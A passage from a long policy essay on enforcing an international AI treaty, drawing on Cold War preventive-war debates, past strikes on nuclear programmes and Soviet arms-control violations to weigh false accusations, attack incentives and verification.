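Monitors also have to avoid false accusations, which is difficult when violations are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 large sites that could hide a forbidden cluster, including data centres, factories and cryptocurrency mines. Analysts think there is a 10% chance that one of them does, and that the other 999 are innocent. Their screening method flags 95% of guilty sites and only 2% of innocent ones.

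Suppose a detection method that seems accurate flags about 20 innocent sites, and each flagged site has only about a one in 200 chance of being guilty. Analysts then apply a second, independent method that confirms 90% of guilty sites and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent ones. On average, the second method would still confirm one innocent site, and a site flagged by both methods would have only an 8% chance of being guilty.

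In practice the evidence could be weaker still, because both checks might be wrong about the same sites. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, can look like a data centre both in a thermal image and in its electricity records. If the second check repeated the errors of the first, it would add almost no evidence.

A whistleblower's evidence would help much more. Suppose a whistleblower left the analysts certain that one of the 1,000 sites was guilty but didn't know which. The chance that a site which failed both checks was guilty would rise from 8% to 46%. If the government then refused an inspection, that would be further evidence of guilt, but Coe and Vaynman's trade-off means that an innocent government might refuse too. If guilty governments refused 90% of the time and innocent ones 30%, a refusal would raise the figure to about 72%, which would still leave an attacker with more than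 a one in four chance of bombing an innocent site.

The more harm a government expects from a violation, the less certain it would need to be before attacking. Suppose a strike on a suspected site would bring a loss of 10 through retaliation, whether or not the site was breaking the agreement, and would prevent a loss of 100 if it was. Striking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a violation was above 10%, so the government would hold back at 8%. If it put the preventable loss at 1,000, because it expected the rival's AI to dominate or kill everyone, it would strike at any chance above 1%. It would therefore attack at 8%, even though it knew the site was probably complying. Governments that take superintelligence most seriously could thus be the most dangerous to a rival that was keeping the agreement.

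An inspection would usually be better than either of the two choices this calculation considers. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year, about enough to visit every site flagged in the example. Daley also recommends graduated responses, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. A government could reasonably take those steps at 8%, since it could reverse them if the suspicion proved false.

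All of these alternatives take time. Inspectors could clear an innocent site in about a week, which would be soon enough if the suspected training run had months to go. But if analysts thought the run would finish in three days, the government would have to decide whether to attack before anyone could look inside. Better algorithms shorten training runs, so they would make a real violation harder to stop and an attack over a false alarm more likely. Critics of MAIM worry about poor visibility for much the same reason. A treaty would reduce the danger only if its inspectors could reach a site faster than a cheat could finish a model.

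## Whether leaders would strike first, and what strikes achieve

A government may be sure that its rival is cheating and still decide not to attack. The United States faced a similar choice twice in the early Cold War, as first the Soviet Union and then China built nuclear weapons, and both times it chose not to attack. Neither country was breaking an agreement, but each threatened to end an American advantage, as the follower does in the opening case. Other governments have since attacked nuclear programmes, which provides some evidence of what attacks achieve.

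### The American debate of 1945 to 1954

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it had very few at first. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by occupying Western Europe. American leaders also expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place in August 1949.

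Early in 1950 President Harry Truman asked for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb that might follow it, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*. State Department planners led by Paul Nitze finished the review, known as NSC-68, that April. They expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to land about 100 on the United States. Officials came to call 1954 the year of maximum danger.

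Nitze's team nevertheless rejected preventive war. They thought most Americans would find it unacceptable and doubted that it would work, since the surviving Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. But they wanted the United States to be ready to strike preemptively if it had warning of a Soviet attack. They also proposed a huge military build-up, and after the Korean War began, American defence spending more than tripled.

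Preventive war still had supporters after this rejection. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his remarks. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

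The historian Marc Trachtenberg named his 1988 article, "A 'Wasting Asset'", for the fear that America's nuclear lead was losing its value. He found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common among officials and officers until late 1954. Two reviewers in a later H-Diplo/ISSF scholarly roundtable on his work, Richard Betts and Jost Dülffer, thought he pressed this point a little too far. The records show that many people discussed preventive war, but they are weaker evidence that any president came close to ordering one.

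Eisenhower came closest to supporting preventive war in his 1953 letter about the burden of permanent readiness, where he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war "at the most propitious moment". In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, replied that this would violate the principles on which the nation was founded.

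In June 1954, Eisenhower asked senior officers what anyone would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok after a victory. In August, he told reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. His government had formally rejected preventive war by the end of the year.

These were close to the conditions in which the formal models predict war. American officials foresaw a large shift in power, gave it a date and believed that the rival was hostile. They still waited, mainly because they expected a war to be horrific and couldn't see what winning it would settle. The year of maximum danger passed without a Soviet attack. Rearmament may have helped deter one, so the forecast wasn't necessarily foolish, but if American officials had gone to war because of it, they would never have learned that they could have waited.

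### China in 1963 and 1964

President John F. Kennedy seems to have taken an attack on China's nuclear programme more seriously. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show how far his government went in studying ways to prevent a test.

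In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay China's bomb. In April the Joint Chiefs, who had been asked how to make China accept a ban, listed measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to blockade, sabotage, air attack and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought it unrealistic for the United States to act alone in using open force. China might retaliate, and even if it signed a ban under pressure, nothing would guarantee that it kept its word. He thought Soviet support could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

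Kennedy's advisers therefore approached Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin in May, without success. At a White House meeting in June about the test-ban talks, someone raised "the possibility of an accidental drop" on China's nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded this in his diary, but the government's published record left it out, as the National Security Archive's *the possibility of an accidental drop on chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) points out.

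In July Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to finish the test-ban treaty. He told Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He was quarrelling bitterly with the Chinese, but could hardly discuss with the Americans an attack on another communist state. He also predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

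American officials kept looking for a way to act without him. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos against the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another operation like the failed 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, which he thought had relied more on hope than on realistic planning. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The attack would have needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

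Historians disagree about what Kennedy intended. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy was pressing for a strike. Burr and Richelson show that Bundy was wrong about the planning, but they don't claim to know what Kennedy would have done.

### Why no attack followed

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first to examine carefully whether an attack was worthwhile, in studies he finished in 1963 and 1964. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American nuclear forces could reach China but not vice versa, and because Chinese leaders had been cautious despite their rhetoric. He saw the main danger as political. Frightened neighbours might move closer to China, but the United States could reduce that risk by reassuring them.

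Johnson thought an attack would delay China's bomb programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. A successful attack could discourage India and Japan from building bombs of their own, but American planners might not know about every target.

The worry about the targets was justified. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, a CIA-led assessment from July 1963, states that gaps in American knowledge "remain substantial". Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. It used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had been producing it since January 1964. Johnson had thought that plant might never be finished. Even a perfect raid on Baotou in spring 1964 would have left the uranium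 for the bomb untouched.

The timing was no easier to judge. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a document showing that the Air Force had warned of a possible Chinese test as early as 1961. In August 1964, CIA analysts made the opposite error, predicting that China would not test before the end of the year.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to attack it without provocation. They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow once more. Bundy met Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, again ten days later, but Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

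The president also had an election to win in November, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson can't say how much each consideration influenced him. The Soviet refusal removed the option the Joint Chiefs had thought most promising, but Robert Johnson's analysis may have mattered more in the long run because it gave officials a reason to think they could live with a nuclear-armed China. Within eight years President Richard Nixon had visited Beijing, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

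That reassurance would be harder to offer about AI. China was far weaker than the United States in 1964, so American leaders could risk being wrong about its intentions. A rival that had reached parity and was close to a decisive strategic advantage would leave much less room for error. On the other hand, China in 1964 couldn't have answered an attack with nuclear weapons.

Robert Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack on China if it were openly flouting worldwide arms control agreements, but he expected China to test a nuclear weapon before governments could negotiate them. An AI treaty would provide the justification that Washington lacked in 1964, even if no clause in it authorised force.

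Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same question about China, which by then had a small nuclear arsenal. In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were clashing on the border, Moscow threatened China's nuclear programme, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious.

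### Attacks that governments carried out

Israel, the United States or both have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. None of these countries had nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked much less than they would have against China or Russia.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it had started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack had strengthened Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build one, without a firm decision or a well-organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far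 more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which supporters of the raid cite as evidence that it worked, but Iraq had come much closer to building one.

An attack can backfire in this way if the rival then speeds up enough to more than make up the lost time. Suppose a rival has 24 months of work left at its present pace, and an attack destroys 12 months' worth, leaving 36. If the attack provokes the rival into working twice as fast, it finishes in 18 months, six months earlier than if nobody had attacked. Any increase in pace above 50% would make the attack counterproductive. A rival that was only three months from finishing when it lost the same 12 months of work would have to work more than five times as fast to finish earlier, which is unlikely for a project that was already rushing.

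Attacks are therefore most likely to backfire against a state that isn't trying very hard, as Iraq wasn't in 1981. In an AI agreement, that is a state that is complying. It may be using a small share of its chips for permitted research, and if a rival bombed it by mistake, it could leave the agreement and use the rest to train a forbidden model. An attack on a real defector in the middle of a race has less potential to make matters worse, provided the defector doesn't retaliate.

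The attack on Syria was more successful. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed an almost finished reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The United States had declined to bomb it because its intelligence agencies, though confident that the building was a reactor, had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that he had lost a reactor and did not need to retaliate. Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. But the country depended heavily on North Korean help, had put most of its effort into one building, and was in civil war within four years.

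Stuxnet, malware experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to two years, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The sabotage avoided an immediate war, but after researchers found the malware in 2010, Iran knew what to look for.

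Fifteen years later, on 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and attacking its military leaders and scientists. American aircraft and missiles hit the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. President Donald Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" them. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was closer to two years.

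The enriched uranium was the harder problem. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025. The inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but by November they still could not visit the bombed ones or verify where the uranium was.

The loss of access also made Iran's intentions harder to judge. American intelligence agencies had concluded in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. The attacks might have frightened its leaders away from trying, or persuaded them that only a bomb could protect them. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again.

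The Iranian case is probably the most useful of these for planning an AI agreement, because Iran had several protected sites and many trained people. The attackers destroyed buildings and machines quickly, but they couldn't account for the most important material afterwards. A government that attacked a suspected AI project might similarly lose its inspectors just when it most needed to know what had survived.

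Repeated attacks would be much more dangerous against a nuclear power. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack delayed the rival by two years and carried a 5% risk of nuclear war. A twenty-year delay would then take ten attacks, with a combined risk of about 40%. A policy that looks tolerable for one attack can therefore become reckless if the attacks have to be repeated.

### How likely an attack over AI would be

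Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Their RAND framework has four main variables. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes these variables from the published version of the study.

| Variable | Raises the pressure to attack | Lowers it |
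|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Large, sudden and hard to reverse | Slow, with time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | A few vulnerable sites are essential | Sites are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders expect to avoid a general war | Leaders expect severe retaliation |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | The rival is expected to attack or make extreme demands later | The two sides expect to live together |

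The variables matter in combination. A leader who expected a sudden and permanent loss of power might still hold back if an attack would only delay the rival. A leader with an excellent military option might see no reason to use it against a country that seemed content with the current balance of power.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This judgement is based on theory and scenarios rather than a measured frequency, and even a low probability is alarming if the war could be nuclear.

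The second finding is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, because MAIM depends on the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider less likely. One plausible reason is that a state without AGI would have to attack a rival that might soon be much stronger, whereas a state with AGI could feel safer from retaliation.

In the opening case, this means the defector might be the one to attack. If it reached AGI first, it could try to stop the former leader from catching up by striking the leader's data centres. A government preparing for defection should therefore put at least as much effort into surviving an attack as into carrying one out. This supports the case that Burdette and Demelash also make for protected and dispersed data centres.

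Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

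They are less confident about what would happen if the danger became obvious. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Burdette and Demelash also consider this sort of sudden, lasting shift in power the most dangerous, so sceptical and worried writers largely agree about what would make leaders attack and disagree more about how likely those conditions are.

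The Cuban missile crisis only partly supports the worry. Kennedy took great risks, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that many of his military advisers wanted, and he negotiated. The Soviet Union had already put tactical nuclear weapons on the island without his knowledge, so an invasion after the air strikes could have led to nuclear war.

Whether leaders would strike first depends heavily on what they believe about AI. Clark points out that telling governments how powerful AI could become might help them prepare for it, but could also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them uninformed would hardly be safer, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the same complacency that discourages preventive war can lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control.

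Governments would probably sign a strict AI treaty only if they already believed that advanced AI could be decisive or catastrophic, so disbelief would no longer keep them from attacking each other. The treaty would also make forbidden training look much more dangerous than it does today. That would leave fear of retaliation and doubt that an attack would work as the remaining restraints. Estimates of how likely leaders are to strike first without a treaty may therefore be too low for a situation in which a treaty is breaking down.

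War could also start without a deliberate attack on an AI project. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims, more likely to turn into war. In 1964, Robert Johnson listed Taiwan among the places where China might retaliate. An attack there now could cut off much of America's chip supply. This might deter Washington, but it might tempt Beijing if China had become less dependent on Taiwanese factories than the United States.

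### Data centres, copied models and researchers

A large data centre resembles Osirak in that it is expensive, fixed and hard to hide. It is also a realistic military target, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. However, neither host country had nuclear weapons, and the attacks show that data centres are vulnerable without showing that destroying some of them would stop a national AI programme.

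The delay caused by an attack would depend on what the defector had left. In the earlier example, a forbidden run took 290 days on 100,000 chips. If an attack on day 90 destroyed half of them, and the engineers had a copy of their progress elsewhere, the remaining work would take 400 days instead of 200. A delay of 200 days could be enough for the former leader to catch up. But if the defector owned a million chips and had used only a tenth of them for the run, it could move the work to other sites and lose perhaps a few weeks. A large lawful computing industry would thus reduce the delay from an attack as well as shorten the defector's breakout time.

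The number of targets also matters. The American attack on Iran in June 2025 concentrated on three sites, whereas Mazarr's objection to MAIM involves hundreds of AI-related targets. An attacker might not need to hit them all to cause a useful delay, but each additional target would make the attack look more like the start of a general war. Robert Johnson had the same worry about a large bombing raid deep inside China.

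Once training is finished, destroying the data centre achieves much less. A trained model can be copied and kept in several places, so an attacker could never be sure that it had destroyed the last copy. Iran could have moved its enriched uranium before the attack, but it couldn't have copied it. Destroying data centres could still limit, for a time, how widely the defector used the system. But a threat to attack after training would do little to prevent breakout, so leaders would face pressure to act earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

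Attacks have affected a programme's people less predictably than its other parts. Iraq still had the scientists it needed after Osirak. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran had been training others for decades. AI expertise is spread even more widely, across companies, universities and countries, and much of it is published. An attack could scatter a research team for months and frighten some of its members into leaving. It could also persuade people who had refused to work on weapons or forbidden models that their country needed them.

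## How the superpowers planned for cheating after nuclear parity

Around 1970 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. Over the next two decades the two countries signed several agreements to limit these weapons, and each made plans in case the other cheated. This is the closest precedent for an AI agreement between equals. But the Soviet Union mostly refused to sign until it had caught up, whereas the follower in the opening case signs while it is behind and reconsiders once it has caught up.

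Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that earlier American proposals were too obviously one-sided. A freeze would have preserved the American lead, so Soviet leaders rejected it. Once the two sides were roughly equal, American negotiators could offer equal limits that looked fair. Parity can therefore make an agreement possible, though it also gives a follower a reason to leave one built around the leader's advantage.

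### What the agreements limited

Podvig (2008) uses Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* to count 1,254 modern Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1970 and 1,416 in 1976. The United States had only 1,054, but it had more warheads in total and forces better able to survive an attack. Parity therefore meant that the two arsenals were roughly comparable, not that they matched.

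The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in late 1969 and led to three agreements.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Research, and testing at agreed ranges |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers, frozen for five years | Bombers, accuracy and the number of warheads on each missile |
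| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | Missile launchers and bombers, to 2,400 each at first, with a lower limit for those carrying several warheads | Accuracy, and much of the growth in warheads |

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers on land and at sea, and the United States about 1,710. By 1974, according to the Congressional Record, critics were complaining that it had conceded superiority in numbers. Their more important complaint, as it turned out, was that new technology was making such agreements obsolete almost at once.

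High limits were partly a precaution against cheating. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT for President Nixon, later wrote in the Time article *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the best limit was one that a rival could overwhelm only by cheating on a scale too large to hide.

### Competing within the limits

Satellites could count missile silos but couldn't measure missile accuracy. The agreements didn't limit accuracy, and American officials expected to win a competition to improve it. Maurer quotes Defense Secretary Melvin Laird telling Nixon that the United States could stay ahead under SALT by making its Minuteman missiles more accurate at "a very small price".

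In 1970, the United States also began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. By the mid-1970s, it had about 2,200 warheads on its intercontinental missiles, roughly two per launcher, without having broken the agreement.

The ABM Treaty shows how a government can prepare to leave a treaty while still negotiating it. Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that Laird and his deputy had wanted 12 missile-defence sites. In 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding even the first phase. Laird then supported a strict limit because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level of missile defence that Congress was willing to fund.

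A complete ban would have been easier to verify, since any test would have been a violation. Laird and his allies accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. They also insisted on a right to withdraw, which the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. President George W. Bush used that right in December 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lawfully and build what it forbade. The defector in this case was the United States, which by then was far stronger than Russia. A former leader that fears defection at parity also has reason to consider that a state may leave because it has pulled ahead.

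Like the United States, the Soviet Union signed the treaty partly to compete better in other areas. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites a historian's interviews with senior Soviet officers, who recalled that their missile defences weren't ready and that the treaty freed resources for offensive missiles.

No agreement limited the tracking of submarines, although submarines were the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. In a 2015 article, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued that the United States had been much better at finding supposedly hidden Soviet forces than most scholars assumed. The navy listened for Soviet missile submarines with microphones on the seabed and followed some of them with its own submarines. This advantage depended on noisy Soviet boats and on secrecy. John Walker, an American sailor who sold naval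 codes to Moscow from the late 1960s, helped the Soviet navy learn how exposed its submarines were. The Soviet navy built quieter submarines and kept more of them close to home.

If a treaty capped training compute, research on algorithms would be the obvious place for the same kind of competition. A government that thinks its engineers are better would want the treaty to leave that research unrestricted. Maurer recommends that American leaders look for AI restrictions that would help the United States compete. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, which introduces a later study by Maurer, says his first rule is that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. A rival that read this advice would have good reason to inspect any American proposal for hidden advantages.

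### Whether the competition was futile

According to the theory of mutually assured destruction, neither side can win a nuclear war once both have a second-strike force, meaning enough weapons to devastate an attacker after absorbing a first strike. Extra accuracy or warheads should then have been a waste of money, and a little cheating should have been harmless.

The superpowers don't seem to have believed this, as Green points out in *The Revolution that Failed*. The United States bought weapons that could destroy missile silos, periodically tried to defend its population, and planned for a long nuclear war. *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (Trachtenberg, 2026) traces the written policy from a 1974 directive on limited nuclear attacks to President Obama's 2013 guidance, which still required "significant counterforce capabilities".

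Supporters of the theory reply that military services and hawkish politicians pushed presidents into programmes that the country didn't need. Green thinks the programmes had a strategic purpose, because the stalemate was more delicate than it looked. According to H-Diplo's summary, he argues that a nuclear advantage could strengthen deterrence, reassure allies and give a president leverage in a crisis. Some reviewers in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* weren't fully persuaded. Scott Sagan wanted Green to give more weight to bureaucracies, and Jayita Sarkar wanted him to give more weight to the defence industry.

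The submarine evidence is Green's best support because it concerns the weapons that were supposed to guarantee the stalemate. But following some submarines some of the time falls far short of being able to sink nearly all of them at once. Green shows convincingly that American leaders acted as if an advantage was worth having, though it is harder to show that they could ever have used one.

MIRVs are a good example for the sceptics. The Soviet Union deployed its own in 1974, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads than American ones. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls the American decision to go ahead with MIRVs a self-defeating mistake, because Nixon and Kissinger had underestimated the pace of the Soviet programme. Kissinger said in *Time* that MIRVs were the only offensive programme with funding, that Moscow had ignored hints about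 a ban, and that his government doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones.

The United States eventually did better, but only after another decade, when the Soviet Union was much weaker. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heaviest missiles, a type the United States didn't have. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes the treaty as a triumph of the American idea of stability over the Soviet one.

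### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s the main American fear was a Soviet attack on the Minuteman silos. The Soviets could send two warheads to every American silo using 210 missiles with ten warheads each, and still have almost 1,200 missiles in reserve. A common American estimate was that such an attack would soon be able to destroy 90% of the silos.

Paul Nitze, who had led the 1950 strategy review, described what might follow a Soviet strike on American missiles. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, is named after his account. The president would have lost the only missiles that could quickly destroy Soviet silos. He could still attack Soviet cities with missiles from submarines, but the Soviet reserve would then destroy American cities, so he might give in. Even without a war, Soviet leaders who knew this might take more risks. American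 strategists called the years before new American missiles could arrive a "window of vulnerability".

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces. Nitze was a member, and most of the others already thought the agency was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. The panel concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Later official estimates moved some way towards this view and rated Soviet missiles as more accurate.

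Analysts measure accuracy by the distance within which half the warheads would land. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. If the typical miss distance is m metres, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

1 − 0.5^((300/m)²)

and the table shows what two warheads per silo would do to a force of 1,000, ignoring missiles that fail to work.

| Typical miss | Basis | One warhead succeeds | Silos that survive |
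|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | American estimate of improved Soviet missiles in the late 1970s | 63% | About 140 |
| 400 m | Soviet tests of the same missiles | 32% | About 460 |
| 700 m | Two of the types the Soviet Union deployed in the mid-1970s | 12% | About 780 |

The 300-metre figure is invented, but the miss distances come from Podvig, who found the Soviet test results in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet official. The Americans had been right about the number of missiles but badly wrong about how well they worked. Using actual warhead yields, Podvig calculates that the Soviet force took until 1991 to barely reach the ability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. Some projections of the force's size were also too high. One gave up to 14,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s, but Podvig's figures for 1985 add up to fewer than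 6,500.

These records are better evidence of what the missiles could do than of what Soviet leaders wanted. Soviet engineers were trying to improve accuracy and might have liked to do it faster. Podvig adds that Soviet planners had decided around 1970 to put their missiles in stronger silos so that they could retaliate after an attack, and that retired officers denied seeking a first strike, though they would probably say that in any case. But the "window" didn't depend only on Soviet intentions, and it was much narrower than people feared. Even after a successful attack on America's silos, its submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy.

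The idea persists even though the evidence no longer supports it. RealClearWire's *Restraint or Escalation* (January 2026) still described a widening window and more than 3,000 accurate Soviet warheads, a number that is about right for 1979.

A government judging a rival's AI would face a worse version of this problem, because it couldn't count the important things from above. An outside panel could usefully check official estimates, but Team B consisted mostly of people who shared one suspicion. A better panel would also include experts who thought the rival was weaker than it looked, and would ask both groups to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

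### A radar, a germ programme and a missile

All three of the following violations lasted for years, but outsiders found them in quite different ways.

| | Work began | Washington accused Moscow publicly | Moscow admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Decision in 1979 | 1984 | 1989 |
| Biological weapons | Expansion from about 1973 | 1980, over one outbreak | 1992 |
| Cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty | Flight tests by about 2008 | 2014 | Never |

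The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, which stopped either side from using them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. One of its buildings was eventually more than 80 metres tall. Construction had probably begun a year or two earlier, but analysts had no reason to search that area.

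Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which even critics of the Reagan administration didn't believe. Former Soviet officials later said it was meant to close a gap in early warning. Building at a legal site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have been expensive because of the permafrost. The officials had expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat it as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials thought its location suited it to missile defence, and that question remains open.

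The United States demanded for six years that the Soviet Union tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the SALT II limits, partly in response to Soviet violations, but he took no measure aimed specifically at the radar. He declared in March 1987 that compliance was essential for future agreements, but signed a new one nine months later. Mikhail Gorbachev offered several times to trade the radar for concessions before agreeing in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions. The Soviet Union had damaged its reputation and spent a great deal of money on a radar that never worked.

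American persistence helped, but so did a Soviet leader who wanted better relations and lower military spending. The case is encouraging about detecting very large data centres but much less so about deterring violations, because Soviet officials expected to be caught and built the radar anyway.

The Soviet Union hid its biological programme far better. The 1972 convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the UN Security Council. From about 1973 it expanded its weapons research through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions publicly the following March. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible.

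Better evidence came ten years later, in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the scale of the work. British and American leaders confronted Gorbachev in private because they didn't want to endanger his reforms or other negotiations. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991, but the Soviets were evasive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, and Russia agreed to open its sites to Britain and the United States. The visits stopped within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories. The US State Department still says that Russia has an offensive programme.

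By violating the ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union gained nearly two decades of research and an arsenal its rivals didn't have. It never used these weapons in a war, and it is hard to find a dispute in which they helped, partly because secret weapons can't frighten anyone. A secret AI system could be more useful, because its owner could use it for research, espionage or cyberattacks without revealing it. Like the Soviet program Biopreparat, work on AI algorithms would have a civilian explanation and few visible signs, so a government might need a defector to expose it.

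The third case, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, began as an American success. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. Maurer calls it the best example of using arms control to steer a rival into an unfavourable competition. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan 2017) quotes President Vladimir Putin calling the treaty effectively "unilateral disarmament" by the Soviet side. A party may be especially eager to escape a treaty that its rival regards as a clever bargain.

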